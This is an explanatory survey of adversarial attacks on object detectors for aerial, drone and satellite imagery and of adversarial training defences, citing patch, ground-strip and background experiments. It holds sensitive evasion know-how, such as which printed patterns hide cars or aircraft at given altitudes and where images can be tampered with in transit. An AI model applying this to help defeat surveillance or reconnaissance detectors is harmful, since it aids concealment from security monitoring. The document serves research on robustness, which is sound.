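# Adversarially robust object detection in aerial, drone and satellite imagery

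## Detectors for overhead images and adversarial examples

An object detector is a program, now almost always a neural network, that draws a box around each object of interest in an image and labels its type. Detectors applied to satellite, aircraft and drone images help with traffic monitoring, port management, urban planning and military reconnaissance. An adversarial attack alters the image, or the scene in front of the camera, so that the detector misses objects, reports objects that do not exist or puts its boxes in the wrong place. Researchers in adversarially robust detection try to build detectors that keep working under such attacks.

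In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) photographed a car park from a drone 60 metres up and ran the pictures through a car detector. The detector gives every box an objectness score, which is its confidence between 0 and 1 that the box contains an object, and the team used a cut-off of 0.5. Unaltered cars scored above 0.9. The team then computed adversarial patches, which are colour patterns confined to one region of the scene, to lower the score. They printed the patches on sheets of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres and laid them on car roofs. The scores of two cars fell to 0.315 and 0.396, so the detector no longer reported them, although both were in plain view.

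Comparing an optimised patch with a random pattern helps show how much of that loss comes from the pattern and how much from simply covering the roof. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, pasted patches into street photographs taken from above. Mean average precision, an accuracy score explained below, fell from 56.22% to 5.98% with an optimised roof patch and to 20.01% with a random pattern on the roof. Woo and Lee attribute the loss mainly to the optimisation, but the random pattern accounts for 36 of the 50 points lost on this measure. The objectness scores support their explanation better, falling by an average of 73% with the optimised patch and 29% with the random one.

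### From pixels to boxes

*On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023) describes modern detectors as having two main parts, a backbone and a head. The backbone turns the pixels into a grid of features, which are numbers that indicate edges, textures and shapes. The head turns these features into boxes and classes. Engineers usually train the backbone first to classify everyday photographs, then train the whole detector on images with labelled boxes.

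The head produces far more boxes than there are objects. YOLOv3, the detector in the car park case, lays three grids over the image and outputs three candidate boxes for every cell. For an image of 256 by 256 pixels, the grids have 8, 16 and 32 cells per side, which gives 4,032 candidates, most of them on empty ground. Each candidate has a score for every class and, in the YOLO family, an objectness score.

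Many heads output corrections to a preset box, called an anchor, instead of the box's coordinates. This is called box regression. *Object Detection in Aerial Images* (Ding, Xue and colleagues, 2021) defines the horizontal corrections as t_x = (x_b − x)/w and t_w = log(w_b/w), where x and w are the anchor's centre and width, and x_b and w_b are those of the true box. For an anchor 20 pixels wide, an output of t_x = 0.1 moves the box 2 pixels sideways, and t_w = 0.2 widens it to about 24 pixels. An oriented bounding box needs one more output for its rotation angle.

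A detector usually proposes several candidate boxes for the same car. A routine called non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the boxes that remain.

Detectors differ in how they organise these steps:

- A two-stage detector, such as Faster R-CNN, first proposes regions that may contain objects and then classifies and refines them.
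- A one-stage detector, such as YOLOv3, predicts classes and boxes in a single pass.
- A detection transformer (DETR) predicts the objects of an image together, as one set.

An attacker who wants to hide a car has to suppress every candidate box on it, at every scale. For this reason, the US standards agency NIST (2025) rates detectors as harder to evade than image classifiers, which give one answer per image. The defender also has more outputs to protect, because wrong class scores, low objectness or displaced boxes can each spoil the result. A detector's training loss sums classification and position errors.

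### Scoring a detector

Whether a predicted box counts as correct depends on its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box, which is the area the two share divided by the area they cover together. If a car measures 20 by 10 pixels and the predicted box is the same size but sits 4 pixels too far along the car's length, the boxes share 160 square pixels and together cover 240, so the IoU is 0.67. That is enough for a test that requires 0.5 but not for one that requires 0.75. The same 4-pixel error on a lorry of 60 by 30 pixels gives an IoU of 0.875, which passes both tests.

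Average precision (AP) combines precision, the share of predicted boxes that are hits, with recall, the share of true objects found. For example, if a test set contains four cars, the detector's boxes might be, in order of falling confidence, hit, hit, miss, hit. Precision is 1 when the detector finds the first car, 1 at the second and 3/4 at the third. The detector never finds the fourth car, which contributes 0. Each car accounts for a quarter of the recall, so AP = (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0)/4, or about 0.69. If the same detector has an AP of 0.51 for ships, its mean average precision (mAP) over the two classes is 0.60.

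AP50 is the average precision (AP) when a detection counts as correct at an IoU of at least 0.5. *Dense Multiscale Feature Fusion Pyramid Networks for Object Detection in UAV-Captured Images* (2020) describes a stricter convention for drone images, which averages AP over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Results under the two conventions are not comparable.

### What changes when the camera looks down

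The ground sampling distance is the width of ground that one pixel covers. In the second version of DOTA, a large dataset by Ding and colleagues, this distance is 0.1 metres for images from aircraft, and 0.81 and 0.72 metres for those from the Chinese satellites Gaofen-2 and Jilin-1. A car 4.5 metres long spans 45 pixels in the aircraft images and about 6 in the satellite images. In this dataset, 77% of objects are between 10 and 50 pixels high, compared with 43% in COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs.

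Overhead scenes are also crowded, though unevenly. *DOTA* (Xia, Bai and colleagues, 2019), the paper on the dataset's first version, describes images of about 1,000 by 1,000 pixels that contain 1,900 objects, while some images sixteen times as large contain only a handful.

Gravity keeps most objects upright in ordinary photographs, but seen from above, a ship or a lorry can point in any direction. An upright box around a slanted ship also contains a lot of water, and often part of the next ship. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Oriented Object Detection in Optical Remote Sensing Images using Deep Learning* that NMS then tends to delete real objects. For example, if two ships of 100 by 20 pixels lie side by side at 45 degrees, 5 pixels apart, their upright boxes have an IoU of 0.46. Ding and colleagues set NMS to delete upright boxes with an IoU above 0.3, which would remove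 one of the ships even without an attack. Oriented boxes around the same ships do not overlap.

Finally, the scenes are too large for a detector to process at once. A typical Gaofen-2 image in DOTA measures 29,200 by 27,620 pixels. Ding and colleagues cut such scenes into tiles of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, starting a new tile every 824 pixels, which gives roughly 1,200 tiles per image. Neighboring tiles overlap by 200 pixels, so any object smaller than that appears whole in at least one tile. They then map all boxes back to the full scene and remove duplicates with NMS.

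### Datasets

Seven public datasets recur in the research on robustness. Ding and colleagues compiled most of the counts below.

| Dataset | Images | Labelled objects | Classes | Box type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOTA-v1.0 | 2,806 | 188,282 | 15 | oriented |
| DOTA-v2.0 | 11,268 | 1,793,658 | 18 | oriented |
| DIOR | 23,463 | 192,472 | 20 | upright |
| HRSC2016 | 1,061 | 2,976 | 1 (ships) | oriented |
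| UCAS-AOD | 1,510 | 14,596 | 2 (vehicles, planes) | oriented |
| NWPU VHR-10 | 800 | 3,651 | 10 | upright |
| VisDrone, still images | 10,209 | about 350,000 in the training images | 10 | upright |
| COWC | 53 large scenes | 32,716 | 1 (cars) | centre point only |

The DIOR total comes from *Generalization-Enhanced Few-Shot Object Detection in Remote Sensing* (2025). A variant, DIOR-R, labels the same images with 192,518 oriented boxes, according to *RICapBench* (2026). The table's estimate for VisDrone is based on an average of 54 objects per image across 6,471 training images, as reported in *A Survey on Deep Domain Adaptation and Tiny Object Detection Challenges* (2021). COWC marks only the centre of each car, so Du and colleagues trained their detector on COWC-M, a version with 25,384 small annotated images.

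A result on DOTA means little without the version number. Without any attack, the most accurate detector that Ding and colleagues tried reached an oriented-box mAP of 73.76% on version 1.0 and 52.81% on version 2.0. HRSC2016 has only 444 test images, according to *Low-Rank Adaption on Transformer-based Oriented Object Detector for Satellite Onboard Processing* (2024), so small differences in AP deserve little weight. The VisDrone test set is open only during certain competitions, so *SFFNet* (2026), a detector for drone images, was evaluated on the 548 validation images.

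### Adversarial examples and how to compute them

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed to make a model give a wrong output. In the most common digital setting, the attacker may change every pixel, but only slightly. The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the most that any pixel may change, usually expressed as a fraction of 255 brightness levels. A budget of 8/255 lets each pixel change by up to about 3% of the full brightness range, which people rarely notice.

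Within the budget, the attacker looks for the change that raises the model's loss, its measure of error, as far as possible. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

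Here x is the original image, x^t the altered image after t steps, y the correct label, θ the model's parameters and L the loss. The gradient ∇L shows for each pixel whether more or less brightness would raise the loss. The sign function (sgn) keeps only that direction, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the same step size α. The projection Π then moves any pixel that has left its allowed range back to the edge of that range, which keeps the image in the allowed set x + S. With ε = 8 and α = 2, a pixel that starts at brightness 120 moves two levels at a time and stays between 112 and 128. Li and colleagues attack detectors with the same ratio of α to ε and 20 steps, which is enough for a pixel to reach the edge of its range and move back.

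PGD may not find the worst possible change to an image. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly. They concluded that other gradient-based attacks would do little better. The experiment tested classifiers of small images, so it is weaker evidence about detectors.

### Training against the attack

Adversarial training puts adversarial examples, made against the model as it learns, into the training itself. For a classifier, Mądry and colleagues state the aim as a min-max problem:

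$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

In the inner maximization, the attacker takes an image x with label y, drawn from the data D, and finds the allowed change δ that increases the loss the most. The trainer then chooses the parameters θ that minimize the average loss under these changes. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images and updates the parameters on the altered images with their correct labels.

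If the inner maximum were computed exactly, a low enough loss would guarantee that no change within the budget fools the model. PGD finds only a lower bound on that maximum, so a low training loss is evidence of robustness but not proof. Training also takes much more computation, because ten PGD steps add ten forward and backward passes through the network to every update. NIST also notes that accuracy on unaltered images (clean accuracy) usually falls as accuracy under a stated attack (robust accuracy) rises.

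### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its parameters, and can compute the gradients that PGD needs. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the adversarial example on a different model and then uses it against the target. A model's accuracy can differ widely between the two. The classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attack and more than 64% against transfer attacks.

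An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines it as an attack designed after the defence is completely specified and limited only by the threat model, which states what the attacker may do. Knowing the model's parameters is not enough if the attacker then runs only a standard attack. Some defences distort the gradients so that PGD fails to find damaging changes to the image that still exist. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) with attacks tailored to each, although the defences' designers had already tried adaptive attacks of their own.

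Researchers disagree about whether weaker attacks are worth testing. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for such experiments, rejects the study of attackers who do not know that a defence exists. *ARMOR* (2026), on car detection from above, treats the uninformed attacker as the most practical case. It uses transfer attacks to judge whether a defence is feasible, then adds attacks made with knowledge of the defence as a harder test. Reporting both is reasonable. A defence tested only against transfer attacks may still stop an attacker who has a printed sheet and no access to the model, but its score does not show how well it would work against someone who has read the paper describing it.

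### Kinds of evidence

Claims about the robustness of overhead detectors rest on five kinds of evidence, which can establish different things. Calculations, such as how many pixels a roof-sized pattern fills in a satellite image, can rule out an attack but cannot show that a feasible attack would succeed. Controlled digital experiments vary one factor at a time over thousands of images, but they give the attacker direct access to pixels, which someone who prints a pattern and places it on a car does not have.

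Outdoor trials capture the effects of printing, sunlight and the camera, but their samples are small. Du and colleagues used three cars at two sites and left some combinations of light and movement untested, partly because flights needed civil aviation approval. Woo and Lee's paper repeats the outdoor figures of Du and colleagues, so together the two papers report only one outdoor trial. Hardware tests show whether a defended detector runs fast enough on a computer that a drone can carry, but a good frame rate is not evidence that the detector resists attack. Benchmarks test many detectors against the same attacks, which allows a fair ranking for those attacks only.

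## What an attacker can change, by calculation and in outdoor trials

Editing an overhead image requires a different kind of access from altering the scene below the camera. In the scene, an attacker can put a printed pattern on the object, lay one beside it or replace the ground under it. At satellite resolution, some of these changes cover very few pixels.

### Who could carry out each attack

An attacker needs access to the image itself to make small changes to every pixel, the kind that a perturbation budget limits. The attacker could be an intruder in the network where the detector runs, an employee who can write to the image archive, or someone who intercepts the link between the camera and the analysts. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, doubt that the network intruder is a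 realistic case, because someone with that much access could do more damage by other means. They find interception more plausible where one service collects the images and another processes them. Their objection is weaker if the attacker wants to stay unnoticed, because a missed detection in a normal-looking image may not prompt an investigation the way missing files would.

Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Contextual Adversarial Attack Against Aerial Detection in the Physical World* that cameras cannot capture perturbations too faint for people to see. An attacker who can alter the scene but not the image therefore needs a pattern with strong colours, and can place it only on surfaces within reach.

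For a patch on a car, that surface is the roof, and the car's owner can apply the patch without access to the defender's computers. Computing the pattern is harder, because most of the trials assume white-box knowledge of the detector. Du and colleagues defend this assumption because a detector may come from open-source code, or an attacker may be able to reverse-engineer a closed one. The assumption also shows defenders the worst case. The pattern has to fit on one flat panel, a limit that digital experiments can easily ignore. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, note that no one could attach a single patch that spans a lorry's cab, the gap behind it and the cargo bed, as some digital patches do.

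Du and colleagues also designed a ground pattern of three strips, each 3.2 by 0.2 metres, placed around three sides of a car. The car itself needs no modification, but the attacker must control the parking space, and the car loses its protection when it drives away. The strips were unsuitable for the team's car park because they would have covered the neighbouring cars.

An altered background replaces the whole surface around the object. Lian and colleagues designed such backgrounds to be placed around parked aircraft without changing the aircraft. The printed area has to be about as large as the aircraft, so the method suits someone who controls an airfield.

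A person looking at the image can see most of these patterns, so Kong, Liang and Ren (2024), in *Environmental Matching Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection*, matched roof patches to the colour of sand or grass. An attacker who doesn't mind being noticed has cheaper options. Hartnett and colleagues observe that low-cost camouflage and decoys already exist, so an adversarial patch is of most interest if it works better than they do. A plain tarpaulin over the car would be an obvious comparison, but neither of the outdoor trials described below includes one.

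### How many pixels a printed pattern fills

The table gives the sizes in pixels of a 4.5 by 1.8 metre car, the 1.189 by 0.841 metre roof sheet that Du and colleagues printed, and one of their ground strips. The sizes at drone heights are based on the camera that Shrestha and colleagues simulated, which has 1,280 pixels across an 84-degree view. xView is a public dataset of satellite images.

| Ground sampling distance | Example | Car (pixels) | Roof sheet (pixels) | Ground strip (pixels) |
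|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 m | Jilin-1 satellite | 6 × 2.5 | 1.7 × 1.2 | 4.4 × 0.3 |
| 0.30 m | xView | 15 × 6 | 4 × 3 | 11 × 0.7 |
| 0.084 m | drone at 60 m | 54 × 21 | 14 × 10 | 38 × 2.4 |
| 0.03 m | drone at about 20 m | 150 × 60 | 40 × 28 | 107 × 6.7 |

At 0.3 metres per pixel, the roof sheet has the area of about 11 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so the attacker controls roughly 33 numbers. At 0.03 metres, the sheet fills about 1,100 pixels and the attacker controls more than 3,300 numbers. In the satellite image, the sheet covers at most six pixels completely, even if it lines up with the pixel grid, and the other pixels it touches blend its colours with those of the roof. A ground strip is narrower than one of these pixels, so every pixel it touches also contains asphalt or car.

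The camera averages out fine detail as well. If a pattern has R cells along a side of s metres and the ground sampling distance is g, Shrestha and colleagues calculate the number of cells that fall side by side within one image pixel as

$$\rho = \frac{Rg}{s}$$

The roof pattern of Du and colleagues is 200 cells wide and 160 high. At 0.3 metres per pixel, ρ is about 50 in one direction and 57 in the other, so each image pixel averages nearly 2,900 cells. At 0.03 metres per pixel, each averages about 29. Printing the pattern more finely does not help the attacker, because each pixel averages out the extra detail.

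This calculation rules out attacks that rely on fine texture in images taken from orbit. Some arrangement of 11 coloured pixels might still hide a car, because the sheet covers about 12% of the car at any resolution and a car of only 90 pixels gives the detector little information. Du and colleagues conclude that printed patches threaten the processing of satellite images, but their outdoor evidence consists of pictures taken from 40 and 60 metres.

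A large object gives an attacker more pixels to change but also a larger area to cover. An airliner 40 metres long spans 133 pixels at 0.3 metres per pixel and about 55 at 0.72. A square background 40 metres wide would cover some 17,700 pixels at the finer resolution and 3,100 at the coarser one, less the area of the aircraft. It would measure 1,600 square metres, compared with one square metre for the roof sheet.

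### Outdoor trials with cars

Du and colleagues filmed a car park from a drone at 60 metres, and a side street from 40 metres with a camera on the tenth floor of a building. They computed separate patches for each site, using 500 photographs of the car park and 780 of the street. They then filmed their cars with and without the printed patches, for 2,126 frames at the car park and 5,225 at the street. The table gives the average objectness score with the patch divided by the average without it, so lower values mean a stronger attack.

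| Site | Car | Roof patch, parked in sun | Roof patch, parked in shade | Roof patch, moving | Ground strips, parked in sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street, 40 m | grey | 0.251 | 0.255 | 0.343 | 0.429 |
| Street, 40 m | white | 0.285 | 0.197 | 0.286 | 0.748 |
| Car park, 60 m | grey | 0.509 | – | – | – |
| Car park, 60 m | white | 0.746 | – | – | – |
| Car park, 60 m | blue | – | 0.208 | – | – |

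Roof patches cut a car's detection score by 25% to 80% (ratios of patched to unpatched score of 0.746 and 0.197). Whether that hides the car depends on its score without the patch. A score of 0.9 would fall to 0.18 with the largest cut, far below the cut-off of 0.5, but only to 0.67 with the smallest, so the car would still be detected. In sunlight, the patches worked much less well on the grey and white cars at the car park than at the street. The camera was higher at the car park, which may be the reason, but the camera itself, the surroundings and the patch also differed.

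The thousands of frames come from only five combinations of car and site, and successive video frames are far from independent. The outdoor results also include no printed random pattern for comparison. In the digital version of the car-park test, a random pattern cut objectness by 51% and the optimised patch cut it by 88%, so some of the outdoor loss probably comes from covering the roof.

Ground strips could outperform a roof patch in digital tests, but they did worse outdoors. When Woo and Lee pasted patches into images of the street, three optimised strips cut objectness by 85.51%, compared with 72.59% for a roof patch and 67.43% for strips along two sides only. In the outdoor trial by Du and colleagues, strips left both cars with a much larger share of their score than roof patches did in the same light. Woo and Lee suggest that small placement errors and changes of viewpoint disturb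 a pattern on the ground, whereas a roof patch moves with the car. Another possible explanation is that a strip 0.2 metres wide covers few pixels, so losing even a few could weaken it. The trial cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Even the digital ranking depends on the measure. By mAP, the roof patch was slightly stronger, leaving the detector with 5.98% compared with 7.46% for the three strips. Both teams also computed some patches with simulated rain, fog, snow and changes in brightness, to see whether they would hold up better under varied conditions. These patches were weaker in every comparison by objectness, but stronger in every comparison by Woo and Lee's mAP figures, with the roof patch leaving 4.10% instead of 5.98%. Woo and Lee conclude that weather simulation does not help, but only their objectness results support this. Du and colleagues printed only patches made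 without it, so the outdoor trial does not show whether it helps.

The attack failed in a second outdoor trial. Hartnett and colleagues, most of them at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, filmed a Jeep in the Californian desert, mostly from 400 feet (122 metres). They attached patches up to 4 feet (1.2 metres) wide to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. Across 22 video sequences and four versions of Faster R-CNN, they found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

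The same patches had worked in digital tests. On a detector trained on COWC images, the smaller of two optimised patches cut mAP from 0.45 to 0.19, while a random patch of the same size reduced it only to 0.40. Close-up phone photographs of the printed sheets also triggered false detections, so a simple printing fault is unlikely.

Hartnett and colleagues suspect that scale was the main problem. One of their digital patches was 160 pixels wide in images with 0.3 metres per pixel, equivalent to an object 48 metres across, or 40 times the width of the printed sheet. If their drone had the 84-degree view assumed in the table above, the sheet would have been about 11 pixels wide in a frame of 1,920 pixels. In a digital test, shrinking either the patch or the image to 89.5% of its original size also undid the attack completely, and training a patch at varied sizes did not improve the results.

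The two teams draw opposite conclusions about the threat, but differences between their trials could explain both outcomes. Du and colleagues photographed each site beforehand, from the height at which the detector would later see it, and computed patches only to lower objectness. Hartnett and colleagues used existing images of other places and computed patches to raise the detector's total loss, which tends to create false detections on the patch. Their detectors were also poorly matched to the desert, and the one trained on xView reached only 0.05 mAP on unaltered xView images. The comparison cannot isolate one cause, but it suggests that an attacker benefits from preparing patches with photographs taken at the right site and height. A drone operator could make this harder by varying the altitude.

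### Simulations and scale models

Flights are expensive and hard to repeat, so other teams use rendered scenes or scale models. A scale model can reproduce the pixel geometry exactly, because shrinking an object and its distance from the camera by the same factor keeps the number of pixels it fills the same. It does not reproduce the air between the camera and the ground or the motion of an aircraft.

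Shrestha and colleagues rendered 2,534 views of a box lorry and two pickups in a simulated city, from about 20 to 60 metres up, with a decal 2 metres wide on each vehicle. They measured how often each detector missed a vehicle it had found without the decal, then subtracted the rate for an unoptimised decal of the same size. Optimisation added no more than 2.6 percentage points on any of the four detectors. RetinaNet, one of the two models used to compute the decal, missed 5.3% of the vehicles with the optimised decal and 3.4% with the unoptimised one.

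The decals were effective against one segmentation model, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes; optimising them added nearly 60 points. But the team required the decals to resemble an ordinary design and contain no fine detail, so a less constrained patch might do better against detectors. They also measured a real printer's colours, which were 46% less saturated than the computation assumed. Restricting the decals to these colours weakened the attack on some models and strengthened it on others.

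The same team put printed decals on die-cast model vehicles and recorded no successful attacks. They calculate that the true success rate could still be as high as 13.3%. That would be the upper limit at 95% confidence after zero successes in 21 independent trials, because an attack that succeeds 13.3% of the time has about a 5% chance (0.867²¹) of failing all 21. The 12.1% success rate the team had found in simulation is below this limit, so the trials are weak evidence that the printed decals do not work.

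Kong and colleagues first tested their camouflage-coloured patches in drone images, scaling each patch to 30% of the vehicle's area. With the mAP on unaltered images set to 100, the patches reduced it to between 3.9 and 11.6 on the detectors used to compute them. A random patch reduced it to between 11.4 and 26.3, so most of the drop came from covering part of the vehicle. The camouflaged patches differed from their surroundings by 6.6 to 13.1 on a standard perceptual colour scale, compared with 56 to 58 for conventional patches. To judge whether people would overlook the patches, the team used a neural network's attention map as a substitute for human observers.

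Kong and colleagues put a 2 by 2 centimetre patch on the roof of a model car and photographed it to imitate the view from a drone at 30 to 60 metres. On grass, mAP was 27.4 with their camouflaged patch and 30.8 with a conspicuous patch designed by other researchers. The 3.4-point gap may be chance in such a small test. They did not test a printed random patch, so there is no way to tell how much of either result comes from covering the roof.

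Altered backgrounds had by far the largest effects. Lian and colleagues placed 18 model aircraft on printed backgrounds and recorded the average confidence of four DOTA-trained detectors in detecting them. The black-box column shows the results for a background computed on YOLOv5 and used against the other three detectors.

| Detector | Unaltered background | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
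| YOLOv5 | 0.904 | 0.000 | – |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.996 | 0.264 | 0.128 |
| Swin Transformer | 0.998 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| FreeAnchor | 0.988 | 0.000 | 0.034 |

Lian and colleagues describe the black-box results as drops from 0.893, 0.967 and 0.914, but those are the scores under a competing patch, so the true drops are larger. Faster R-CNN's confidence scores were lower on the background computed for YOLOv5 than on the one computed for Faster R-CNN itself. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector should be able to do at least as well as one without it, so the white-box computation had not found the best pattern.

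Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CBA*, extended the experiment to 20 detectors, using aircraft models at a scale of 1:400 and ignoring detections with a confidence below 0.2. On backgrounds computed against them, ten of the detectors found none of the 18 aircraft, and the average confidence of the others was at most 0.438. The attack still worked when the team varied the lighting and the viewing angle. Backgrounds computed on one detector varied in how well they worked against others. With a background computed on the old YOLOv2, Swin Transformer's average confidence was still 0.861.

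Patches beside the aircraft lost most of their effect when printed, much as the ground strips had with cars. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022) found in a digital test that such patches cut the AP of Faster R-CNN to 30.27%, counting its detections on unaltered images as 100%. In the later experiment with model aircraft, printed patches of the same type lowered the detector's average confidence only from 0.996 to 0.968. Patches on the aircraft kept more of their effect, lowering it to 0.503.

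Covering part of the object accounts for less of a patch's effect with aircraft than with cars. In the digital benchmark, Faster R-CNN's AP was 81.42% with a noise patch on the aircraft and 32.90% with an optimised patch. When the team put one of their earlier patches in the same position and at the same size as a background, it barely affected the detector, so area alone does not explain the backgrounds' success either.

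### Which attacks suit satellites and which suit drones

A patch on a car's roof fills too few pixels in a satellite image to be a good attack. Patterns on larger surfaces, such as a ship's deck or the ground around an aircraft, can cover enough pixels. However, the results for aircraft backgrounds come from tabletop models, and a full-size pattern would have to work through haze and in changing sunlight. Any analyst who opened the image would also notice the pattern, so it would mainly be useful against a system that searches large areas without human review.

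Tampering with the image avoids all of these obstacles. A satellite scene typically passes through a ground station, an archive and sometimes a reseller before software cuts it into tiles for the detector. An insider or interceptor could alter the image at any of these transfers. The attacker must still allow for later processing, because resizing or compression can weaken a computed perturbation.

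Drones fly low enough for a patch on a car's roof to fill hundreds of pixels, and the results from the street and the car park show that a patch can hide a car at that scale. The attack is easiest when the attacker knows the detector and the drone flies at a fixed height, as when it patrols the same route every day. If the drone films continuously while changing height and angle, the detector has many chances to find the car, and the attacker has to make it miss most of the time. Tampering with the image is harder if the detector runs on board, because the image doesn't cross a radio link to reach it.

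Most of the detectors in the physical trials are old. YOLOv3 dates from 2018 and Faster R-CNN from 2015. The newest detector in the simulated-city test, a small version of YOLOv8, lost 6.3% of the vehicles with the stronger optimised decal and 3.7% with an unoptimised one. The attack was different too, so these results are not evidence that newer detectors resist patches better.

If few attackers can edit every pixel, experiments that assume they can need another justification. Du and colleagues see digital attacks as mainly useful for producing examples for adversarial training. Such attacks also let researchers raise the limit on pixel changes in small steps and compare detectors under exactly the same limit, which no outdoor trial allows.

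The results do not carry over to printed patterns, however. Under a budget of 8/255, every pixel may change, but a dark roof pixel at brightness 40 can rise only to 48. A printed sheet can raise it to 200 but leaves the pixels outside the sheet almost unchanged. Each attack can make changes that the other cannot, so a detector can withstand either one and fail against the other. Whole-image budgets are still a reasonable stress test for comparing detectors and training methods, and they directly represent an attacker who can edit the file, but they do not estimate how often a printed sheet on a roof will hide a car.

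## Robust training of detectors and how the methods held up

Adversarial training for detectors is the same as for classifiers, except that the min-max problem uses the detector's loss instead of the classification loss. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers proposed several refinements, mostly to address problems with that loss. When Li and colleagues re-tested three of them under a stronger attack, two did about as well as plain adversarial training and one gave no protection. All of these experiments used ordinary photographs or street scenes.

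### Several errors in one loss

For an image with K labelled objects, Li and colleagues write the detection loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_d = \sum_{i=1}^{K} l_{cls}(\hat{y}_i, y_i) + \sum_{i=1}^{K} l_{reg}(\hat{b}_i, b_i)$$

Here ŷ_i and b̂_i are the predicted class scores and box for object i, and y_i and b_i are the correct ones. The classification term l_cls is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the detector assigns to the correct class. The regression term l_reg measures how far the predicted box is from the true one. YOLO models add an objectness term, which is also computed for candidate boxes that contain no object.

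An attack on either the classification loss or the box loss usually damages both outputs, because both depend on the same backbone. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, showed this on a detector trained only on unaltered photographs. They took a single attack step to raise one loss or the other and examined the predictions before NMS. Each attack lowered both the share of correctly classified candidates and their average IoU with the true boxes. NMS also links the two outputs, because it ranks boxes by their scores. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Object Detectors in the Open Environment*, add that the layers that merge features from several scales can accumulate errors from the backbone.

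Zhang and Wang compared the gradients of the classification and box losses pixel by pixel and found that they differed in size and often in sign. Suppose that brightening a pixel by one level raises the classification loss by 3 and lowers the box loss by 2. An attack on the sum of the losses brightens the pixel for a net gain of 1, but this also slightly improves the predicted box. If one gradient is much larger than the other across the whole image, the smaller one has little effect on the attack.

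Chen, Kung and Chen (2021) describe another imbalance, which arises in crowded scenes, in *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so an attack can keep raising the loss on an object that the detector already misses. Lowering the probability of one car's correct class from 0.01 to 0.000001 adds 9.2 to the loss, while lowering it from 0.9 to 0.1 for four other cars adds only 8.8 in total, although the detector would then probably miss all four.

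Common classes can dominate in the same way. In an overhead tile with 95 cars and 5 ships, the cars supply 95% of the terms in the sum, and the attack may leave the ships almost untouched. Training on such examples does little to help a detector find ships in attacked images.

### Selecting and weighting the attacks

Zhang and Wang's method, multi-task domain training (MTD), avoids mixing the two gradients. For each training image, it works as follows:

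1. Add random noise within the perturbation budget.
2. From there, take one full-sized step that raises the classification loss and, separately, one that raises the box loss.
3. Compute the total loss on both altered images and keep the image with the higher loss.
4. Update the detector on that image, using the correct labels.

They trained SSD, a one-stage detector from 2016, on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with 20 everyday classes. The images measured 300 by 300 pixels and the budget was 8/255. The table gives their results as AP50, averaged over the classes.

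| Adversarial examples used in training | Clean | Classification attack | Box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| From the classification loss | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 |
| From the box loss | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 |
| From the summed loss | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 |
| MTD | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 |

Training on box errors alone protected against the classification attack slightly better than training on classification errors did, which suggests that much of the protection comes from the shared features. Under the same attack, MTD kept 10.8 points more than training on the summed loss did. Zhang and Wang attribute this difference to the conflict between the gradients.

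This explanation is incomplete. MTD chooses between two candidate images, so an exact search over all images within the perturbation budget would find one with a total loss at least as high. Even for a single very small step, following the sign of the summed gradient raises the total loss at least as much as following the sign of either gradient alone. MTD could still help if the search on the summed loss stops short of the maximum, or if an image that thoroughly damages one output is better for training. Conflicting gradients alone do not show that either is true, so the case for MTD depends on whether other teams can reproduce the measured gap.

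Chen, Kung and Chen tackled the imbalance between objects and classes with class-wise adversarial training (CWAT). Their attack maximizes

$$\mathcal{L}_C = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{j=1}^{n_c}\left[\bar{l}_{cls}(j)+\bar{l}_{reg}(j)\right]$$

where C is the number of classes in the image and n_c is the number of preset boxes that match objects of class c. The bars mean that each loss stops counting once it reaches 6. For cross-entropy, that corresponds to a probability of about 0.25% for the correct class, so the attack gains nothing by pushing an object further. If every object in the tile with 95 cars and 5 ships matches one preset box, a ship's weight rises from 1/100 to 1/10 and a car's falls from 1/100 to 1/190. The weighting only shapes the attack, and the detector still learns from its ordinary loss.

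CWAT also saves computation by using each batch of images four times in a row. A single backward pass supplies the gradients for updating both the perturbation and the detector, so training avoids the separate attack steps that make PGD computationally intensive.

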